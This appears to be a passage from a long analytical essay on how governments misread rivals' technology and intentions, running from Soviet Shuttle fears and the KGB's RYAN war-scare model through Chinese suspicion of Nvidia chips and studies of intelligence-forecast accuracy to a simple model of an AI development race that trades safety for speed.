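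They found that the Shuttle had no advantage during launch. NASA estimated that putting a kilogram into orbit would cost $350 to $500 on the Shuttle and $500 on the Saturn V, the rocket that had taken astronauts to the Moon. The spaceplane made up about two thirds of the mass that reached orbit, so an ordinary rocket of the same size could carry about three times the cargo. The Shuttle was also too heavy to manoeuvre much in orbit. It could change its speed by only 190 metres per second, compared with more than 2,000 for a rocket stage of the same weight.

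The Shuttle's only advantage was during descent, when its wings let it steer about 2,000 kilometres to one side, compared with 500 at most for a capsule. A spacecraft returning to its launch site after a single orbit has to steer sideways because the Earth has turned beneath it. The Pentagon had asked for this ability, so the two men concluded that the Shuttle's main purpose was to fly single orbits from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.

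They then noted that NASA required the Shuttle to be able to land with 14.5 tons of cargo, exactly the amount it could carry from Vandenberg into a near-polar orbit. They concluded that this military load had determined the design, and that the 29.5 tons it could carry from Florida was a by-product. When they mapped possible flight paths from Vandenberg, the first orbit always seemed to cross Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union. The Shuttle would arrive from the south, while most Soviet early-warning systems faced north.

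Finally, they worked out how the Shuttle could attack Moscow. It would dip into the atmosphere, drop a nuclear bomb from 67 kilometres up, then fire its engines and glide home to California. The bomb would reach the city three or four minutes after its release. They expected the Shuttle to fly mainly reconnaissance missions in peacetime, and called its scientific missions a "good cover".

The mathematicians correctly inferred from published figures that military needs had shaped the Shuttle, but satellites could explain those needs without the Shuttle being a bomber. Day's *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* describes a NASA requirement for a flight that would collect an 11,340-kilogram satellite and return to Vandenberg. That was the mass of HEXAGON, a secret American reconnaissance satellite.

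They also made plain mistakes. They thought an American presidential report had called the Defense Department the Shuttle's main potential user, when it had only called the department an important one. They believed that one of NASA's planned flights would pass over Moscow, although it was designed to avoid Soviet territory. And they did not explain how the Shuttle would release a bomb during its dive, even though its cargo doors were on top and could not open during re-entry.

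The Soviet analysts' most important mistake was to overlook the possibility that NASA had fooled itself about the space shuttle's savings, which, according to The Space Review, is what had happened. Suppose they had begun with a 60 per cent belief that the savings were real, 30 per cent that NASA had fooled itself, and 10 per cent that the savings were a cover story for a weapon. Showing that the savings were not real would have raised the chance of a cover story to 25 per cent, but the chance that NASA had fooled itself would have risen to 75 per cent.

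### Who gained from the Soviet reading

The Soviet government approved its own shuttle, Buran, on 17 February 1976, and Keldysh signed this study on 24 March. The study therefore can't have persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to build Buran, although veterans of the Soviet space programme later said it did. But a more general suspicion of the American Shuttle led to Buran. The first aim of the decree approving it was to counter the "likely adversary" in the military use of space, and the decree required Buran to carry about as much as the Shuttle. Soviet institutes had advised in 1974 that such a vehicle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988.

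Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze benefited from the alarm. They took two of the Academy of Sciences' three seats on Buran's coordinating council, and their institute received a larger role than in earlier space projects. But these gains came after the study, and others with a stake in the Shuttle threat did not accept their argument. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky called it "nonsense", although by then his bureau already had the job of building Buran's airframe.

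The two men's experience explains their reading of the American plans better than their interests do. In his memoir, *Космические встречи* (2017), Sikharulidze recalls working earlier on the Soviet "global missile", calculating how a warhead should leave a low orbit to hit its target after less than one circuit of the Earth. He then found much the same weapon in the American plans. The Soviet Union also had no civilian space agency, which made it harder for Soviet experts to believe that NASA was one.

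Even so, the Soviet analysts sometimes treated both high and low requirements as signs of hostile intent. The US Air Force had asked for the Shuttle to have a lot of sideways range, which they took as a sign that it was a bomber. The Air Force had also asked for much less capability than NASA wanted in the "tug", a rocket stage for moving satellites between orbits, and they took this as a sign that it planned to attack Soviet satellites. When Keldysh suggested warning Washington that Moscow would treat every Shuttle pass over Soviet territory as aggression, Sikharulidze objected that nobody could tell an attack from a scientific flight. He was right, but this also meant that no number of scientific flights could count against his theory.

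Sikharulidze had some encouragement for his theory. In November 1976 an American newsletter reported that the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas had studied dropping test warheads from the Shuttle onto a range in Alaska, at about the latitude of Moscow. The Shuttle never flew from Vandenberg, yet in 2017 he was still defending the theory, arguing that a Shuttle launched from Florida could have dived over Moscow. He had little left to gain by then, which suggests that he believed it. The Soviet misreading of the Shuttle was mostly an honest mistake by people who knew much less about American budgets than about rockets.

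### The KGB's score for the danger of war

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, began using a computer model to try to measure the American threat. The model was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had asked for Team B in the 1970s.

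About 200 KGB employees fed data into the computer. It held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The computer calculated Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

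| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo every month. The review repeats a partly censored claim that Moscow would attack first within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no sign that the military had tied its plans to the score.

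The scale relied on the KGB's assumption that the United States might attack if it became overwhelmingly stronger, so KGB analysts were using a measure of strength to judge American intentions. If the Soviet economy did badly, the score fell and an American attack appeared more likely, even if American intentions had not changed. The KGB had little historical basis for its assumption, since the United States had not attacked in 1961, when it found out how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

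### What Moscow asked its officers to find

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. The KGB ordered its stations abroad to look for evidence and asked about the president's airborne headquarters, the plans for replacing dead leaders, and the movement of money, gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings.

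A list like this produces false alarms even in peacetime. Suppose a station watches for 100 signs of war, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing in any fortnight for some harmless reason. In a peaceful fortnight the officers will see about five signs, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 per cent. If they report only what they find, headquarters will receive about five warnings every two weeks. Headquarters can interpret these warnings only if it knows that the other 95 signs were absent and that five is the normal number.

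The KGB partly recognised this problem. In February 1983 it began requiring stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, its first request for negative reports. But officers also had to be willing to report that they had found nothing new. In the London station, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was near, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. Officers who send alarms on request will send them whether or not war is coming, so their reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

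### How frightened Moscow was

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and called their statements to the contrary "propaganda". President Reagan was less sure and, according to the National Security Archive, asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether "all the huffing and puffing" was for show. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the fear had been real, and that the agencies had defended a strong conclusion by explaining away facts that did not fit it.

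The board's best evidence of Soviet fear is what the armed forces did. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours, and by the mid-1980s they could launch in 20 minutes. The military bought 5 to 10 per cent more equipment in 1983, apparently at the expense of civilian goods. These steps were costly and Moscow did not advertise them, so they are better evidence than speeches.

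In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The National Security Archive lists features that Moscow could have mistaken for real preparations, including new release procedures and, in the larger exercise around it, a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, but historians such as Simon Miles and Mark Kramer doubt that Soviet leaders thought an attack was imminent. The board's evidence is consistent with their view, because a military that has discovered it is vulnerable to surprise will want faster submarines whether or not it expects an attack soon. The case that the Soviets had a lasting fear of American superiority is strong, and much stronger than the case that Moscow came close to war that November.

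Some Soviet officials found the fear useful. It gave the KGB an urgent mission, and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, cited the American build-up when he pressed for more military spending. But the KGB's score showed that the Soviet Union was losing, which its leaders are unlikely to have wanted to hear. Soviet leaders also tended to treat worst-case estimates as facts. Warsaw Pact sources put the range of the new American Pershing II missile at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany, but its actual range was 1,800.

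### Chinese suspicion of American assurances

In 2014, French reported two Chinese objections to the missile defences that the United States was developing against North Korea. Chinese leaders said that the systems threatened their nuclear deterrent and showed that the United States intended to contain China. The first objection could be right whatever Washington intended, because even limited defences matter to a country with few missiles. The second is weaker, because building the defences was little evidence of American intentions towards China. An American government worried about North Korea would have built much the same systems whether or not it wanted to contain China.

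French uses missile defence to introduce the problem but takes his detailed evidence from earlier crises. In 1950, Chinese leaders accepted weak evidence of American hostility and then rejected evidence of restraint. That summer, President Truman threatened to defend Taiwan. His wording was ambiguous, the American fleet never arrived in full strength, and he had signalled earlier that year that he might abandon Taiwan's government. Chinese leaders still believed the threat and called off their invasion within two days. That autumn, they dismissed Truman's promises to respect China's border with Korea.

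This double standard followed their expectations. In 1958, when Mao believed that the Americans were weak and afraid of war, he doubted their threats to defend two groups of islands near the Chinese coast.

Nixon's approach to China around 1970 comes closer to a test of motive. After Soviet troops clashed with Chinese forces on their border, China had a reason to want American friendship, and its leaders gradually accepted assurances of a kind they had long distrusted. French partly credits Nixon, who repeated his assurances for years and backed them with actions such as ending regular naval patrols in the Taiwan Strait. China's interests and the quality of the American evidence changed at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

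### The suspected back doors

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington lifted its block on the H20 chip, and asked about the risk that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking, as well as unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

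Beijing had good reason to think that some Americans wanted to know where exported chips were. In May two congressmen, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry "security mechanisms" that could detect smuggling. Foster, a physicist, said the technical tools to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands already existed.

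The bill was much weaker evidence about the H20. If every Nvidia chip already reported its location, Congress would have had less need for a law requiring it, so the bill slightly favours Nvidia's denial. A mechanism for finding a smuggled chip also might not be able to switch it off. A cautious buyer could still refuse to rely on Nvidia's denial, because the company would lose its Chinese sales if it admitted to a back door. The regulator was entitled to ask for proof, but it made no public case that the chips were unsafe.

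### The claim that Washington wants to hold China back

Chinese commentators made a broader accusation after the American rules of November 2026. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who said American officials were stretching the meaning of national security and using the controversy around Jensen Huang as a pretext for tighter controls. China's Commerce Ministry was more restrained, saying the new rules undermined market rules and disrupted semiconductor supply chains.

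American statements and actions supported some of these claims better than others.

| Chinese claim | American evidence |
|---|---|
| Washington wants to hold back Chinese chipmaking | Strong. The 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese factories back to older processes |
| It also wants to protect American companies | Some. In 2025 John Moolenaar of the House committee on China said China must not use American chips to "undercut American innovation" |
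| National security is only a pretext | Weak. Moolenaar also cited China's military, whose own tenders asked for Nvidia chips |
| The Huang controversy is a pretext | Weak. Washington had wanted tighter controls for years, but it also had evidence of smuggling to investigate |

Washington had announced the first claim, so Chinese officials did not have to infer it from clues, as Soviet scientists had tried to do with the Shuttle. But a government can try to slow a rival's chipmaking because it fears the rival's army, wants to protect its own companies, or both. The controls would look much the same in each case.

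### What closed archives hide

Both Chinese suspicions suited Beijing. Fear of back doors in American technology gave companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and an American plot would explain why those companies were short of chips. But American officials with no stake in Huawei's sales might have reached the same conclusion about the 2022 rules from the rules' stated aim.

Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the United States "has always wanted to tighten controls", and that it eases them for a while and then revokes the licences. Both tighter and looser rules fit this reading, but it can still be tested because it predicts that no relaxation will last. The American reversals of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that prediction, while several years of stable licences would count against it.

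The regulator accepted the word of unnamed experts but demanded documents from Nvidia. This may be a double standard, but it is unclear whether the regulator demands as much from Chinese chipmakers. The timing is more suspicious, because Congress had been considering the tracking bill since May, yet the regulator summoned Nvidia only after sales could resume and the chip again threatened Huawei's market. However, the chip's security also began to matter to Chinese buyers at that point, so an honest regulator might have acted in the same month.

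Private papers could settle such questions, as they did for Buran. The decree that approved it stayed in the archives for almost 30 years, and until then many writers credited the wrong study. French could use the recollections of Mao's colleagues to reconstruct the crises of the 1950s, but outsiders studying Beijing's recent decisions have mostly official statements and leaks. The suspicion of Nvidia was convenient and Beijing published no proof of it, but outsiders can't tell whether the officials believed it. The most useful document would be a report on the H20 that Chinese engineers wrote before the summons. If they had examined the chip and found nothing, the case for a self-serving reading would be much stronger.

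## How often official readings of rivals are wrong, and in which direction

Historians study the missile gap and the KGB's search for signs of war because they were failures, so such cases can't show how often governments misread their rivals. If analysts made 1,000 judgements about a rival and got 50 wrong, historians might write many books about the worst five and almost nothing about the 950 correct ones. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith of the CIA recalled that he tried to work out a "batting average" for the estimates by counting the right and wrong judgements, but found it impossible. Researchers have since calculated accuracy rates for some narrower sets of forecasts, and the rates vary widely.

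### Canadian analysts and NATO officers

The most encouraging results come from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a government intelligence unit had made between March 2005 and December 2011. Unusually, the unit's analysts put numbers on their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts on each subject then established what had happened.

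In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that did not. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that does not as 0. Lower scores are better. The analysts averaged 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened. Their main fault was too little confidence, especially on hard and important questions. The forecasts would have matched events better if every 75 per cent had been 90 and every 90 had been 100.

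About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities were too vague to score cleanly, and some others used words such as "could" instead of a number. Including all of these made the average score only slightly worse, at 0.09 to 0.10. A later study by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found them accurate but underconfident.

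Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College found almost the opposite in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending four staff colleges, from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each respondent read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and judged the chance that each was true, making 63,130 judgements in all. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true just under 60 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

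The officials' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280. They could have scored 0.250 by answering "50 per cent" to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence outweighed that benefit. If 57 per cent of the statements in a group are true, an official who says 90 per cent each time will average about 0.35, while one who says 57 per cent will average under 0.25.

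Friedman also found that the wording of a question affected officials' answers. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions the average total was 110, because people find it easier to think of reasons a statement might be true than reasons it might be false. An official asked whether a ban is hurting a rival may therefore give a higher figure than one asked whether the rival is coping, even if neither cares about the answer. This error is unmotivated, but it can serve an interest if the people who run the ban also choose the question.

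The two studies measured different things. The Canadian analysts were specialists who wrote about their own region in reports for policymakers and could choose which forecasts to make. Friedman's officials answered set survey questions on many subjects, and he treats their answers as a measure of intuition. An agency's considered estimate of a rival's chip production is more like the Canadian reports, while a minister's first reaction to a new Chinese phone is closer to the survey. But the Canadian result doesn't transfer easily to technology, because the analysts were forecasting political events that everyone could later observe, and a rival's factory output may stay secret for decades.

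It is also unclear how much an agency's procedures improve on the intuitions of its staff. Friedman cites research in which groups corrected their members' biases, and other research in which groups made those biases worse, particularly when the members already agreed. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American intelligence analysts and found them overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. That result is uncertain because other people had to judge what probability each report implied. *Too Soon to Tell if the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate Than Intelligence Reports* reports that these readers' answers closely tracked their own opinions about the events. The scores may therefore partly reflect the readers' opinions.

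Nuclear weapons programmes are a closer comparison with chips and AI models. Miller (2021) collected nearly 200 assessments that American agencies made between 1957 and 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct, but accuracy changed greatly over the period. The assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s. Miller concluded that the agencies had learned from their early failures.

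### Soviet forces in the 1960s

During the same years, American forecasts of Soviet missiles got worse. In a 1976 essay, "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?", reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the popular claim that American officials always exaggerated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race. He gathered all the long-range forecasts of Soviet strategic missiles and bombers that he could find in the defence secretaries' annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972, and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed.

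Most of the 51 forecasts gave a high and a low figure. The low figure never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and even the high figure reached it only nine times.

These totals overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because each forecast included missiles that American satellites had already counted. Wohlstetter imagined a forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 launchers, when it always adds 100. In the first year he predicts 10 and the rival has 100. In the tenth he predicts 910 and the rival has 1,000, so his forecast looks much more accurate even though the error is still 90 launchers. When Wohlstetter removed the ICBM silos that were already finished or under construction, the typical forecast predicted only about a third of the later increase. That proportion fell by about eight percentage points a year.

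Wohlstetter used a single series of documents, which made it hard for him to pick convenient examples. He was a prominent critic of the arms control movement, and his result suited his views. But Raymond Garthoff, who rejected most of Team B's claims, also found that the ICBM forecasts of these years were much too low.

Still, the 51 forecasts are not independent tests, because they cover only ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers, and many repeat the same belief that the Soviets would soon stop building. The starting date also matters, since a series that began in 1957 would have included the missile gap, when the ICBM forecasts were far too high. Even then, Wohlstetter pointed out, Americans greatly underestimated how many shorter-range missiles the Soviets were aiming at Europe.

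Wohlstetter's critics thought the longer record showed that American officials had overestimated the Soviet threat. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that over the previous 20 years the threat had seldom turned out greater than the estimated "worst case", and that pessimistic officials tended to treat worst cases as probable. The criticism of officials is fair, but the claim about worst cases is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's figures, at least for the number of weapons. In 42 of his 51 comparisons, the Soviets had more weapons than the highest American estimate.

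A government can underestimate how many weapons a rival will build and still overestimate what each one can do, as Americans did with the Soviet Union. In the late 1970s, supporters of new American missiles warned that Soviet ICBMs would soon be able to destroy American ones in their silos. They expected this "window of vulnerability" to last from the early 1980s until the new missiles were ready. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) uses Soviet documents to show that the Soviet missiles were less accurate than American intelligence had believed and could not have carried out such an attack.

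Wohlstetter suspected that policy preferences had contributed to the low forecasts. In January 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who was resisting the armed services' requests for larger forces, reminded Congress of three forecasts from the missile gap years that had been far too high. He asked it to bear them in mind when considering the new forecast for 1967, which turned out to be about 120 silos too low. Wohlstetter thought it more likely that "wishes and policy leanings" had kept officials from noticing the underestimates than that McNamara had deliberately hidden them.

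The Air Force's record is evidence against self-interest as the main explanation. Until 1963 it predicted well above the other agencies. Yet by 1964 even its highest figures for the more distant years were too low, and in 1967 it accepted the common forecast on one technical condition. A belief about Soviet aims that all the agencies shared explains the errors better than any agency's interest in its budget. Embarrassment over the missile gap probably helped that belief last, since an analyst who guessed high risked repeating a famous mistake. Unlike the agencies Miller describes, the missile forecasters seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from their earlier failure.

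### Missiles in Cuba

The best-known case of American intelligence agencies being too reassuring about a rival is their special estimate of Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba, completed on 19 September 1962. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. The agencies recognised that nuclear missiles on the island would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely and judged either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They wrote that Moscow evidently understood that an offensive base might provoke the invasion it was trying to prevent.

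Soviet ships had already begun delivering the missiles. An American U-2 photographed them on 14 October.

Much of what the analysts could see fitted both explanations. The Soviets were sending anti-aircraft missiles, which they would have done either to defend Cuba or to protect nuclear missile sites from spy planes. Because the deliveries were about equally likely under either explanation, the analysts had to rely on what they already believed about Soviet caution. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to hide something more dangerous. Senior officials also knew, according to *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, that once those missiles were working, the Soviets might be able to shield new developments from American detection. A lack of photographs would then be weaker evidence that there were no such developments.

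Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimate, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He wrote that the board missed the decision because it could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a later review for the CIA, Michael Douglas Smith had no doubt that the estimators' conclusion was wrong, but he found that they had not committed all the errors critics usually blame for intelligence failures, such as assuming that a rival thinks as they do or failing to offer alternative scenarios.

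One wrong conclusion doesn't prove the reasoning was bad. If the analysts had given Soviet missiles in Cuba a 10 per cent chance, they should have expected to be surprised by about one such forecast in ten. They gave no number, so nobody can include the estimate in a score like the Canadian one. It is also hard to see how missing the missiles would have benefited them. During the missile gap, analysts had expected Soviet leaders to be bold and had predicted hundreds of missiles that did not exist, but in 1962 they expected caution and failed to predict the deployment to Cuba.

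### What leaders and agencies notice

Errors also depend on which evidence people pay attention to. Keren Yarhi-Milo's comparison of British and American archives shows how differently leaders and intelligence agencies judged adversaries, though it did not test whether their judgments were correct.

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, relied heavily on his meetings with Hitler to judge him. In September 1938 he told his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". The British chiefs of staff instead counted German soldiers and weapons, and in April 1938 they had estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Both methods gave results that were too reassuring, since the war began in September 1939. A British military attaché in Berlin who also considered German readiness came much closer, predicting in November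 1938 that Germany would probably go to war the following autumn.

Yarhi-Milo found a similar division in Washington four decades later. In February 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant without mentioning Soviet weapons. The intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Soviets were opportunistic or set on expansion, but they all argued mainly from Soviet military strength.

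Leaders in the same administration also disagreed about Soviet aims. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed President Carter's view of those aims more than anything else since he had taken office, partly because he felt that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed him personally. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an "aberration" and thought its motive was mainly defensive. The next president, Ronald Reagan, came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after meeting him, but his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his mind.

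The agencies' preference for weapons counts led some of them into a circular argument. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then treated those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions. The missile gap estimators had taken the first step when they worked out how many missiles Soviet planners would want. An agency that assumes China is determined to lead in AI could do the same by predicting high chip production and citing the prediction as proof of China's determination.

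Yarhi-Milo studied judgements about political aims, so applying the results to technology involves some guesswork. But vivid events have clearly shaped views of Chinese technology. Huawei's phone and DeepSeek's model each started a public argument in Washington, while slow changes in factory yields got much less attention.

Interests explained little of what the leaders believed. Yarhi-Milo found no support for the idea that Vance and Weinberger simply held the views that suited their departments, since both still defended those views long after leaving office. This is useful evidence, but people may also defend an old opinion to protect their reputations. The evidence on the intelligence agencies was less clear, and Yarhi-Milo accepts that bureaucratic interests sometimes influenced their readings.

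### Distrusting an enemy's concessions

Vance and Weinberger resembled an earlier secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. In a 1962 article, *The Belief System and National Images*, the political scientist Ole Holsti coded more than 3,000 of Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1959. He tracked how hostile, strong and successful Dulles said the Soviets were, and how good or bad overall. When Dulles saw Soviet policy becoming less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union stayed just as low.

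In 1956, Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. His reading was close to reversible, because a larger army would have been a threat and a smaller one might free workers to build something worse. But it was not absurd, since Khrushchev did want to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers.

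Holsti's figures show a consistent pattern but not its cause. Dulles had a reason to play down Soviet concessions, because he needed to keep Congress and the allies behind a costly defence policy. He also sincerely distrusted communists. Either the political need or the distrust would have produced the same speeches, and a politician's public speeches may not match his private beliefs.

Experiments can go further, because researchers control what people see. During the Cold War, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked passers-by in California about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told the plan was President Reagan's, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44 per cent of those told it was Gorbachev's. Ross called this reactive devaluation, meaning that people value an offer less because an adversary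 made it. In a later experiment by Ifat Maoz and others, Jewish Israelis thought less of an Israeli government peace proposal when they were told it came from the Palestinians.

The participants may have had a good reason to judge the same words differently depending on who had written them. An adversary usually proposes things that benefit it, so knowing who wrote an offer is evidence about what its details might contain. The experiments show that distrust affects how people judge an offer, but they would be better evidence of motivated inference if they also showed that people discounted the offer more than the adversary's past offers justified.

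In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied costly signals, which should be harder to dismiss. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who had needed the least reassurance changed their views the most. Costly signals therefore moved people's views further apart, which Kertzer and his colleagues took as a sign of motivated scepticism.

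Two people's estimates can move further apart without either having a motive to misread the evidence, though. Suppose both agree that a concession is three times as likely from a peaceful government as from a hostile one. After seeing a concession, one goes from 50 per cent sure that the government is peaceful to 75 per cent, and the other goes from 5 per cent to about 14. The gap between them has grown from 45 points to 61, even though they used the same likelihood ratio. They might also have honest reasons to disagree about the ratio, if one thinks hostile governments often make concessions to buy time.

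Yarhi-Milo describes a stricter test for biased learning, which is whether people with the same beliefs and the same uncertainty respond differently to the same costly signal. This test is hard to do outside a laboratory because the officials who run a policy usually believed in it before they got the job.

Some evidence suggests that results from the public apply to officials. Friedman gave 775 ordinary people recruited online a survey that one group of officials had taken, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. But this comparison concerns confidence, so it doesn't show that officials and the public are equally likely to believe what suits them. Officials also have far more at stake in whether an export ban works.

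### The missing error rate

Nobody appears to have measured how often governments make self-serving errors about a rival's technology. Wohlstetter came closest, but he had to guess what caused the errors he measured. Mandel and Barnes measured accuracy on other subjects, and the experiments on distrust did not involve government agencies.

A proper measurement would need a large set of dated assessments, reliable figures for what the rival had, a record of what each assessor stood to gain, and assessments of the same things by people with less at stake. If agencies with a stake exaggerated a threat in 60 cases out of 100 and those with less at stake did so in 45, self-interest might explain about 15 of the errors, and the other 45 would probably have happened anyway. For AI chips, the most important figures, such as SMIC's yield, are still secret.

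Correcting every alarm by the same proportion would be a mistake when we don't know how often alarms are wrong. Halving the agencies' February 1960 forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers would have made it more accurate, but halving their 1964 forecast would have made it less so.

Knowing an agency's interests is more useful for predicting how its forecast will compare with other agencies' forecasts than for predicting whether it will be too high or too low. The Air Force had the highest forecast in August 1960 and again in 1964, as its budget would suggest, but the first was far too high and the second was too low.

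## What misreading a rival does to a technology race

A wrong estimate can come true because a government acts on it. Suppose a government wrongly believes that a rival is ahead in developing a powerful weapon, so it spends more and skips some safety tests. The rival sees the hurry, doesn't know that a mistake caused it, and speeds up too. Analysts in the first country then correctly report that the rival is accelerating, and their superiors take the report as proof that the original estimate was right.

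When a rival speeds up after seeing a government's build-up, that is weak evidence that the rival had been racing all along, because a rival that was merely frightened by the build-up would be about as likely to speed up. To learn more, the government would have to find out what the rival was doing before the build-up began.

Rivals don't always copy each other's programs. Soviet leaders funded the Buran shuttle after misjudging the purpose of the American Shuttle, but they gave up trying to match SDI once their engineers found cheaper ways to defeat it.

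Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, spoke of an "action-reaction phenomenon". *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967) records his warning that a heavy American missile defence would strongly motivate the Soviets to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted such a defence, called Nike-X. According to the Office of the Historian, they cited a Soviet defensive system, Tallinn, as proof of hostile intent while American intelligence still couldn't tell whether it could stop missiles or only aircraft. Tallinn turned out to be weak. Even a strong system would have been little evidence of hostility, since by the same reasoning Nike-X would have proved the United States hostile.

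### How a wrong estimate costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build AI in which hurrying can cause an accident that harms everyone. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

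A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. If enmity is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a team has a capability of 0.8 and its rival takes no precautions. If the team estimates the rival's capability at 0.3, it can choose a safety level of just under 0.5 and still expect to win. If it estimates 0.7, the most safety it can choose is just under 0.1. The table shows what happens when the estimate is right and when it is wrong.

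| Rival's true capability | Team's estimate | Team's safety | Winner | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Just under 0.5 | Team | Almost 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Just under 0.1 | Team | Almost 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Just under 0.1 | Team | Almost 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Just under 0.5 | Rival | 0 |

The team that overestimates a weak rival gains nothing, since it would have won anyway, and its own choices add about 40 percentage points to the risk of disaster. The team that underestimates a strong rival does even worse here, because it loses to someone reckless. But a rival at 0.7 that knew how careful the team was being could have won with safety just under 0.4, so the harm from an underestimate depends on how the rival behaves.

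In the model, the weaker of two teams takes no precautions when enmity is 1 and each knows the other's capability. The stronger team then sets its safety equal to its lead. If enmity were 0.5, the stronger team would be more careful, choosing safety of 0.2 with a lead of 0.1 and full safety with a lead of 0.5.

### When knowing more is dangerous

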